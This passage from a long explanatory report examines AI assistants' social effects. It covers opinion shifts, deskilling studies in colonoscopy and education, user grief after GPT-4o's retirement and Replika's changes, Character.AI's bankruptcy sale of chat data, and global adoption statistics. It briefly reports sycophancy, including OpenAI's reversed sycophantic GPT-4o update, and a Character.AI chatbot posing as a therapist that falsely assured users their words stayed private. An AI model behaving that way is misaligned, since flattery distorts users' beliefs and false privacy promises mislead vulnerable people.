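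The study treated each conversation separately, so it can't show whether individuals hand over more of their judgement over months. Within a single conversation, the risk of false beliefs usually grew as users built on each confirmation, while reliance on Claude for moral judgements and decisions mostly stayed level.

### When millions of people hear the same answer

A small effect on each person could matter more if a few models push many people in the same direction. Suppose 30% of people use an assistant that moves each of them 1 point on a 100-point scale, and everyone else's views don't change. The population average moves by 0.3 points.

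The same calculation applies to votes. In an election with 10 million voters, 3 million would be users. If 1 in 100 of them switched from one candidate to the other, those 30,000 people would change the gap between the two by 60,000 votes. That is 0.6% of all votes, enough to reverse a very close result but too small for an ordinary poll of 1,000 people to detect.

To sway an election, assistants' influence has to favour one side, last until people vote and reach people who might change their minds. Rival assistants that lean in different directions could cancel each other out, but Hackenburg and colleagues worry about a market in which they don't. Even if everyone had equal access to the best models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for.

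A change in the average is also different from people becoming more alike. If half of an assistant's users rate a policy at 40 out of 100 and half rate it at 60, moving everyone 1 point in the same direction changes the average by 1 point but leaves the two groups 20 points apart.

| What the assistant does | New ratings | Average | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the policy with everyone | 41 and 61 | 51 | 20 |
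| Agrees with each user | 39 and 61 | 50 | 22 |
| Argues against each user | 41 and 59 | 50 | 18 |

A shared default can therefore shift average opinion without reducing disagreement, and sycophancy can push people's opinions further apart without changing the average. The assistant in the basic-income experiment argued against each person's view, which would tend to bring opinions closer together.

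The evidence that AI makes people more alike is clearest for writing. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which people wrote very short stories, and some were offered ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) found that AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Both experiments measured writing done with AI, so they don't show whether people go on to write more alike without it.

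A similar convergence in opinions would be harder to prove. The social-media experiment shows that one instruction can move many people the same way for a few weeks, but the researchers could detect this only because half the participants had a different instruction. If a popular assistant slanted its answers the same way for everyone, there would be no comparison group. Velez and colleagues suggest auditing the assistants instead, by repeatedly asking them the same questions and checking whether the answers become more political. An audit could detect a new slant, but it couldn't measure how many people had changed their minds because of it.

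## What happens when people lose the assistant they rely on?

Dependence is hard to see while an assistant is working. Ruth's letters go out on time whether or not she could still write them herself, and she can talk about her sister any evening she likes. If the service closed tomorrow, she would find out how much of her skill remained and how much she missed the conversations. In a few studies of skills, researchers have compared how people perform with and without AI. Most of the evidence on attachment comes from cases where companies changed or withdrew something their users had grown fond of.

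### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Ruth wrote good letters for years before she had an AI assistant. Suppose her agency now hires Daniel, straight from school, who drafts everything with the assistant from his first day. When the service goes down, both struggle, Ruth because she has lost the skill and Daniel because he never learned it.

To measure how much skill Ruth has lost, a researcher would compare the letters she now writes unaided with those she wrote before she had the assistant. Daniel has no such baseline, so the researcher would have to compare him with trainees who learned without an assistant.

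Ruth still knows what a good letter looks like, so she can spot a bad draft, and some practice might restore her old speed. But Daniel may not notice that anything is missing. If the agency trains all its new staff this way, it will eventually have nobody who can teach new staff to write letters.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. This software isn't an assistant, because doctors don't converse with it, but the same question about practical dependence applies.

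*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The researchers studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

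In those six months, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 unaided colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, about 6 in every 100 patients examined afterwards had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

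Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and that he suspected overreliance on AI partly explained it. An experiment by Troya and colleagues suggests how this might happen, because it found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. Doctors who get used to relying on the software to search the edges of the picture may search them less carefully when it is off.

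However, the Polish study was not randomised. Once the centres had the software, doctors used it for some patients and not for others. If the patients examined without it were younger or healthier, doctors would have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. The time of year might also have contributed to the drop.

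### A longer trial in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took the software away completely. Their trial ran at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Thirteen doctors each aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies before using the software, 100 with it and 100 after giving it up, and together they performed 5,013. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, rather than patients with adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

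| Patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the software was on. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain in skill.

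Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when they did their unaided work. Any habit of relying on it would still have been fresh, and it may fade once doctors lose the software for good. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. People who get little benefit from a tool probably don't rely on it much, so losing it would have had little effect on these doctors.

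The Norwegian trial could still have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. For the inexperienced group, that phase came an average of about 17 months after the first, and the extra practice in between could have hidden a loss.

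Extra practice also makes it harder to interpret a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after clinics introduced the software. The doctors who were best at detection improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Another small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), looked back at the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with the software as beginners did better in later colonoscopies.

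The Polish result is therefore a good reason to keep testing doctors without AI, especially in the first months after a clinic introduces it, but it isn't good evidence that AI permanently erodes their skill. These studies cover one visual task in one branch of medicine, and a lawyer or an accountant who hands whole pieces of work to AI might lose more skill.

### Students who practise with an assistant

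The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to different ways of studying. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in about 50 classes in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum.

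One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints to help pupils solve the problems themselves. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

| Compared with the textbook group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

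These percentages are relative, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 marks in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting through the exercises without doing the thinking they were meant to prompt.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the textbook group was doing worst. The GPT Tutor group scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, but no better in the exam. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but the trial provides no evidence that they taught pupils more than a textbook does.

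The trial covered only four sessions, so it can't show how a year of using either version would affect pupils. They might learn to use GPT Base more sensibly after a bad exam result, or they might fall further behind as each topic builds on the last.

Adults can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant. That group averaged 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and had not worked significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score better than those who had it write all the code. But participants chose how to use it, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

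This trial was small and tested people only once, straight after a short task. A programmer who went on to use the library every day might soon catch up.

### Does it matter if the skill has gone?

Few people mind having lost the ability to do long division quickly. If Ruth will always have an assistant, it may not matter how fast she writes without one, and she can spend the time on something else.

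Even the Polish figures could be compatible with a net benefit. Suppose that software helps doctors find adenomas in 4 more patients per 100 when it is on, but changes their habits so that they miss adenomas in 6 more per 100 when it is off. A clinic that used it for 90 of every 100 patients would gain 3.6 detections and lose 0.6. It would still have a net gain as long as it used the software for more than 60% of patients, the point where the gain (0.6 × 4) equals the loss (0.4 × 6).

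That calculation assumes that patients are interchangeable and that an interruption does no harm beyond the detections it prevents. This is reasonable for a clinic that can postpone appointments when its software fails, but less so when the work can't wait or when one outage hits every hospital in a region on the same day. A rare failure may then do more damage than the average suggests, and staff who have not worked unaided for years would have to cope with it.

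The argument also fails when people need the skill to check the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which programmers have to do when an assistant writes the code. Similarly, Daniel can't spot a wrong notice period in an eviction letter without knowing some tenancy law.

A person can safely forget how to do a task if something else reliably catches the errors. People can safely forget long division, for example, because calculators almost never get it wrong. Assistants do make mistakes, and the user is often the only person who can catch them.

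### The model that users demanded back

People who lose an assistant can also miss it. In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from X that used the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example by calling it a friend, and 13% described practical dependence. About 6% did both. One person who had depended on GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss a huge blow. Lai also quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

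Many people objected to having no choice about losing the assistant. Lai argues that the forced removal turned private grievances into a campaign for users' rights, although nine days of posts can't prove what caused the campaign.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners were campaigning to get a model back and so had a reason to describe their loss as strongly as possible. The 27% figure therefore reflects the campaign's arguments and is weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. Most of the posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

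OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o more carefully the second time, announcing on 29 January 2026 that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company said it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

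That is still a lot of people on a service as large as ChatGPT. The figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o remained available through the company's API, which programmers use to build their own products. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in *Fortune*) described users who were trying to recreate the model before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Users with the right technical skills could therefore keep something close to the old model, while the rest had two weeks before they lost it.

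### The same companion, behaving differently

Users can feel that they have lost a companion even when the company hasn't removed it. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The authority gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

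Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of Reddit forums posted links to suicide hotlines. In late March the company let people who had joined before February switch their companions back to the earlier version.

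De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, attribute these reactions to *identity discontinuity*. The user's account and the companion's name and face stay the same, but the companion's personality changes so much that users feel the original has gone. If they are right, a new model that is cleverer but colder could also cause grief.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's forum rose fivefold after the change, from 0.13% to 0.65%. The timing makes coincidence unlikely, but mental-health problems did not necessarily become five times as common among users, because distressed people may have posted more while contented users stayed quiet.

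*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, car, voice assistant or game character. They expected to mourn only a pet more. But they did not expect losing the companion to disappoint them much more than losing the other things. This difference suggests that they saw the loss as a bereavement and not just as a product getting worse, although people often predict their own feelings badly.

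Users also showed stronger signs of loss after Replika's change than after OpenAI's switch to GPT-5. This fits the fact that Replika sells companionship, while most people use ChatGPT for other things.

### What makes a loss worse

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 cases since 2023 in which a company changed, restricted or closed a service that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, they analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used software to detect language associated with distress, and compared its frequency with trends in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

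After a typical disruption, the odds that a post contained signs of anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it contained suicidal language rose by about 11.5%. These changes are small in absolute terms. If 1 post in 100 had contained suicidal language before, about 1.1 in 100 would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal language is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

The type of disruption mattered more. When a change took away something the relationship relied on, such as a particular model or the ability to role-play, the initial rise in the odds of suicidal language was about 46% greater than after milder changes. When a company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version, the rise in the odds of loneliness was about 49% greater. Some of these differences shrank over the following two weeks.

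Only 8 of the 30 companies' changes came with help of this kind, and only 10 came with adequate notice. The companion app Soulmate gave its users about a week's warning but nothing to help them move. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that some users organised digital funerals. Others tried to recreate their companions on rival services.

Advance notice made no detectable difference to the initial reaction on Reddit, but the analysis compared only 19 events and could easily have missed a benefit. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss, particularly among those who were strongly attached.

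The choice of events probably makes disruptions look worse than they usually are, because when people kept some access, Do and colleagues included the change only if it had provoked a documented backlash. Software that searches for words suggesting distress may also mistake an angry joke about a broken chatbot for genuine distress. The findings are most useful for comparing ways of making a change. A company that has to withdraw a companion has some reason to let users export their data or to offer a transition period, and doing so costs little.

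### Limits on minors at Character.AI

Half of the 30 disruptions happened for safety or legal reasons, so protecting people from an assistant can hurt some of them. Character.AI faced this problem after a 14-year-old user died by suicide and his mother sued. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s on 24 November. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day.

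*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes how users reacted to age restrictions on companion apps. Some said that teenagers used the apps mainly for comfort and creativity, and that limits aimed at sexual content had also taken these away. One person stopped using a service after it asked to verify their face because they feared exposing personal information.

Such complaints don't show that the limits were a mistake. The teenagers most upset by losing a chatbot may be those who had become most dependent on it, so their distress is evidence both that removing it hurt them and that there was reason to remove it. Researchers would have to follow these teenagers for months to weigh the harm against any benefit. The Reddit analysis stops after two weeks, when a person would still miss the chatbot but would hardly have had time to benefit from being without it.

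### The auction of Character.AI

Character.AI's adult users then faced a different risk when the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026) and put almost everything it owned up for sale. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made an opening bid of $10 million one day after it was incorporated. Character.AI tried to keep the firm's backer secret, but the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

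The company announced the result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including its AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month if the court approves.

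Users' accounts, characters and chat histories would move to the new owner. The company says this is not a sale to a data buyer and that the data has to move so people can continue their conversations. Accounts and data belonging to under-18s would not transfer.

Forty-two state attorneys general have opposed Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. They say the data includes the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test and said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." That assurance doesn't bind the bankruptcy court. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that under the November bid, promises about users'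 privacy would end when the sale closed.

When an assistant is sold, an attached user's wish for privacy conflicts with their wish to keep the companion. Deleting the chats would protect their secrets but end the relationship as they know it, while keeping the companion means transferring those secrets to a buyer they don't know. Asking each user to choose would respect both wishes, but it might lower the sale price because many people wouldn't reply.

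Excluding minors' accounts from the sale also protects minors only partly. The company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors, and the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that it lacked effective age checks. The sale includes the company's models too. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until someone has established how the company built the models, since it may have had no right to some of the data. If a model was trained on a teenager's conversations, deleting the teenager's account would not remove what the model learned from those conversations.

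### When an organisation or a country loses access

A business can lose an assistant as suddenly as a person can, and it may have no contract with the company responsible. One example from Do and colleagues is Janitor AI, a companion service that lost access to another company's model because of that company's terms. Its users then lost the model too.

Where people live can add to their risk of losing an assistant. The companion app Chai blocked free use in some countries, and users there first learned of it when the limit appeared on their screens. Replika changed its app worldwide because of an order that concerned users in Italy. A user in Brazil could lose a companion because of decisions by a regulator in Rome and a company in the United States, with no say in either.

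More serious cases could involve a hospital system or a tax office in a country that relies on foreign models. A provider might cut off the country because of sanctions or a change of strategy, or it might go bankrupt. The damage would depend on whether the country still had staff who could do the work without the assistant. A tax office that still employed people able to assess returns would face delays, but its work might stop if it had replaced them years before.

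Using two suppliers protects against one of them going bankrupt. It offers less protection against sanctions if both are in the same country, because one government's decision could cut off both.

#### What open-weight models change

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that other people can run the model on their own computers. Downloaded copies keep working if the developer closes or stops publishing the weights. When Embodied, which made a children's robot called Moxie, ran out of money, it similarly released software called OpenMoxie to preserve the robot's basic functions.

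Running a copy of a model's weights still requires someone to supply the computers and keep the system secure. A government that runs an open model on rented foreign servers can lose access to those servers. The copy also stays as it was when it was downloaded, and the developer may keep later, improved versions closed.

Nobody can withdraw an open model, which is also a disadvantage when the model is faulty. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o for everyone within days. If thousands of organisations had been running their own copies, each would have had to replace the faulty version, and some might never have heard about the problem.

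An open model can be a backup even for people who prefer a commercial one. Ruth's agency could keep a modest model on an office computer for days when its usual service is down. The agency would still need someone who could tell whether the letters were right.

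## Who uses AI assistants, and who does not?

Most people of working age do not use an AI assistant. Microsoft publishes the widest set of national estimates, covering 147 economies, and released the latest on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Microsoft estimates the *adoption rate*, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. This category is slightly wider than AI assistants because it also includes image generators such as Midjourney.

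In the second quarter of 2026, the AI adoption rate among working-age people worldwide was 18.8%, up from 17.8% in the first. The United Arab Emirates (73.3%) and Singapore (64.3%) had the highest rates, followed by Ireland, France and Norway at just under 50%, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026). Thailand's rate was 13.4%. The United States, home of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, ranked only 21st, at 33.0%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

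### The gap between richer and poorer countries

Microsoft divides the world into a richer "Global North" and a poorer "Global South". The 2025 figures come from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), those for the first quarter of 2026 from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest from RYT9.

| Period | Richer countries | Poorer countries | Difference in points | Ratio |
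|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries has widened in percentage points but stayed about the same as a ratio. In early 2025, the richer countries had 98 more users per 1,000 working-age people than the poorer countries, and by the second quarter of 2026 they had 126 more. Someone in a richer country has remained about 1.75 to 1.8 times as likely to be a user, because both groups have grown by similar percentages.

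The gap in growth between richer and poorer countries depends on how growth is measured. Microsoft wrote that adoption in the first quarter grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3), but relative to where each group started, adoption grew 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the second quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South, although rounding could account for the difference.

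A country with few AI users can have faster percentage growth than a country with many and still fall further behind. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the number of AI users grew by 31% in Laos and only 7% in Norway. But the share of working-age people using AI rose from about 6% to 8% in Laos and from 45% to 49% in Norway, so the gap between them grew.

#### Does a widening gap mean that poorer countries won't catch up?

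New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. If poorer countries are on the same S-shaped curve a few years behind, the percentage-point gap in use will widen until growth slows in the richer countries, and then narrow. A widening gap now is therefore to be expected whether poorer countries eventually catch up or level off far below richer ones.

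The odds of being a user give a rough check on whether poorer countries are on course to catch up. In the simplest version of the S-curve, the odds in richer countries stay a fixed multiple of the odds in poorer ones as long as both follow the same path. That multiple has risen from 1.97 to 2.09 since early 2025, which suggests that poorer countries are falling slightly behind that path, but six quarters of approximate data are not enough to be sure.

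Adoption in poorer countries has risen by a little under three percentage points a year. At that pace, they would need more than two years to reach the level richer countries had in early 2025.

Although the adoption rate is lower in the poorer countries of the Global South, their larger population means that about two-thirds of all users live there. The worldwide rate of 18.8% is much closer to the South's rate than to the North's, which implies that about four in five working-age people live in the South. Most research on the long-term effects of assistants has studied users in the North.

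### How Microsoft makes its estimates

Nobody asks these people whether they use AI. Microsoft starts from *telemetry*, the diagnostic data that computers running its software send back to the company. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe how Microsoft turns this into a national figure:

1. Among people who use their computer for at least 90 minutes a month, it finds the share who visit ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or another service on a list.
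2. It multiplies that share by an estimate of how many working-age people have a computer or tablet.
3. It adds phone users, on the assumption that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as other web traffic.
4. It subtracts an estimate of the people it has counted twice because they use AI on both.

Suppose 40% of Microsoft's users in a country use AI and half the population has a computer. Then 20% of the population uses AI on a computer. If phones carry as much web traffic as computers, phones add another 20%. Microsoft assumes that using AI on one device makes a person no more or less likely to use it on the other, so 4% of the population (20% of 20%) uses both. Subtracting these people, who were counted twice, gives an estimate of 20 + 20 − 4 = 36%.

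Someone who likes ChatGPT on a laptop probably also has it on their phone. If half of the computer users in this example also used it on a phone, the overlap would be 10% and the true rate 30%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may overstate the total, but they expect the error to be small.

Many people refuse to send diagnostic data, especially in parts of Europe. In countries where fewer people than average agree to send it, Microsoft blends the national figure with the global average. If the global average were 15%, a country with a measured rate of 50% and half the usual level of consent would be given a figure of 32.5%. This prevents a small sample from producing an extreme result, but it also makes unusual countries look closer to average than they are.

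The figures are least reliable for the poorest countries. The researchers set a minimum of 10% for computer ownership in their formula because they thought the estimates would otherwise be unrealistically low. The adoption rate for a country with hardly any computers therefore depends partly on this minimum. Other countries have only a regional average. In the 2025 data, Nigeria, Niger, Ghana and Mali all have a rate of 8.71%. There is also little telemetry from Russia, Iran and parts of China.

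An adoption rate also doesn't show how much people use AI or what they use it for. Ruth, who talks to her assistant every evening, counts as one user, and so does a man who asked ChatGPT for a limerick once and never used it again.

Microsoft sells an assistant, Copilot, and the cloud computing that many others run on, so it stands to gain if governments spend money to improve a low place in its rankings. The company has published its method and country estimates, but outsiders can't check the underlying telemetry.

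#### Comparisons with other sources

Two independent estimates of the number of AI users roughly agree. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. Microsoft's estimate, 18.8% of the roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, also comes to about a billion. Microsoft's figure should be the larger of the two, because it counts anyone who used AI at all during the quarter. Either Microsoft's estimate is a little low, or the panel's includes teenagers under 15, people over 64 and some people counted twice because they have two accounts.

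The comparison is harder for single countries. The Irish Times' *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds* (2026) reports that about a third of Irish workers use AI in their work, while Microsoft's rate for Ireland is 49.9%. Both figures could be right, because Microsoft also counts students, people without jobs and workers who use AI only at home. The survey also found that almost half of those who use AI at work do so every day, which is only about one Irish worker in six. Telemetry-based rates leave out this daily use at work.

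The World Bank has ranked countries by visits to ChatGPT per internet user. Its ranking broadly agrees with Microsoft's on Singapore, the United States and Canada, but it places Brunei and Suriname near the top. Misra and colleagues suspect that a few heavy users distort the figures for such small populations, which can happen when a ranking counts visits rather than people.

### Gaps within countries

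AI adoption can vary as much within a country as between rich and poor countries. In the United States, it averages 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.7% in counties around smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. The rural figure equals the average for the world's poorer countries in the second quarter.

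Counties with more residents aged 18 to 24 also have higher adoption (28.6%, compared with 20.3% elsewhere). The young residents may not be the ones using AI, because college towns also have more professors and perhaps better internet connections. Surveys of individuals show more directly who uses it. Pew Research Center (2025), in *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023*, found that 58% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 or over. About half of college graduates had used it, compared with 18% of people with a high school education or less. These figures are now out of date and cover only ChatGPT.

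Women use AI less than men in most places researchers have studied. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis et al., 2024) combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found a gap in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. The gap remained even when men and women had the same opportunity to use the tools.

Men and women often do different work, which could explain a gender gap in AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) tested this in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* by surveying 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could be useful and linking their answers to official records. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have used it for work. Users had also earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, so their higher pay can't have come from using it. The survey dates from about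 a year after ChatGPT's release, and people who adopt a product that early may differ from those who adopt it later.

### Excluded or unwilling?

People who don't use AI assistants include those without electricity and those who think chatbots are dangerous. An adoption rate doesn't separate these groups, but comparing it with other figures gives some idea of the size of each.

In its report on the first quarter, Microsoft gives the share of people who use the internet as 90.1% in richer countries and 65.7% in poorer ones. If only people who are online can use AI, then about 31% of the online population used it in richer countries and 23% in poorer ones. The ratio between the two falls from 1.79 to about 1.3. Internet access seems to explain a large part of the gap, though not all of it. (The sums are rough, because the internet figures cover people of all ages.)

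Misra and colleagues argue that the main barrier to AI use in many poor countries is access rather than a lack of interest. Among countries with their own estimates, the 15 with the least internet access had an average of 23% of online people using AI, compared with 20% in the others. In Pakistan, 10% of the working-age population used AI, compared with 33% of those online.

This reading is reasonable, but it probably overstates demand among people who are still offline. The first people to get online in a poor country tend to be richer, younger and more urban than the rest of the population. The researchers expect that newly connected people may have weaker skills or poorer connections. Dividing by a small online population also magnifies any error in the estimate. For Burundi, where only a regional average is available, the method implies that 55% of people online use AI, a higher share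 than in Norway.

Exclusion can't fully explain why people in richer countries don't use AI, since nine in ten are online and fewer than three in ten use it. Some see no use for it, and some object to it. The Danish workers most often cited practical obstacles: their employers restricted ChatGPT, or they felt they needed training first. Workers whose employers block ChatGPT are excluded at work, whether or not they want to use it. The need for training is harder to classify, because it may be a real barrier or a polite way of expressing a lack of interest.

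Distrust may keep other people from using AI assistants. Microsoft cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, a survey by a public relations firm, in which about 67% of people in the United Arab Emirates trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Using AI may also lead people to trust it. People who worry about AI don't necessarily avoid it. Microsoft describes American college students as among the most vocal about its risks, though they also help lead its adoption.

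One survey question may not be enough to show why someone doesn't use an AI assistant. Joseph, the roofer who writes his own bids, might say he isn't interested. But he might have tried a free assistant two years ago on a bad connection, got a useless answer and reasonably concluded that assistants wouldn't help him. A better assistant might change his mind, but it wouldn't persuade someone who objects on principle. The best way to tell the two apart is to offer people a good assistant, with some help using it, and see who still declines.

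### What kind of assistant people get

Two people who both count as users can have very different assistants.

#### Language

South Korea is an example of how much language might matter to adoption. On the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, then the best model available for free in ChatGPT, scored 16. GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Korea's adoption rate rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, one of the fastest increases anywhere. Microsoft attributes the early part of this rise to the models' better Korean, government policy, and a craze in April 2025 for turning photographs into Studio Ghibli-style animation images. How much was due to language alone is unknown.

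The gap between English and Japanese scores on a common knowledge test also shrank, from 20 percentage points with GPT-3.5 to 9 with GPT-4o. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English.

But Korean and Japanese have many well-off speakers and a lot of text for models to learn from. The multilingual test that Microsoft uses to show progress covers 14 languages, and only two of them, Swahili and Yoruba, are from sub-Saharan Africa. The test measures knowledge, so a model can score well and still fail to understand a farmer who mixes two languages in one sentence. Tigrinya speakers, whose translation software is unreliable, are far from having what Korean users now have.

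#### Free and paid versions

Free users can have a weaker model than subscribers. When free users had a model that scored 16 on the Korean exam, subscribers could already use the stronger GPT-4, but the adoption rate counted both groups as users.

A subscription price that seems modest in one country can be unaffordable in another. Going by the national incomes that Misra and colleagues list, a $20 monthly subscription, or $240 a year, is about 0.3% of annual output per person in Norway, 40% in Malawi and more than 100% in Burundi. A developer can charge less in poorer countries, but some people would still have no bank card to pay with.

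#### Countries without the leading services

People in some countries can't use the main American assistants because the company or a government restricts access. Many have turned to DeepSeek, a free Chinese assistant built on an open-weight model. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's 2025 market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. In Africa, where Chinese companies such as Huawei promoted it, people used it two to four times as much as in other regions.

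People cut off from one country's assistants may therefore still have others, but they have fewer to choose from. For example, a Cuban who dislikes how DeepSeek answers political questions can't simply switch to Claude.

#### Models for chosen organisations

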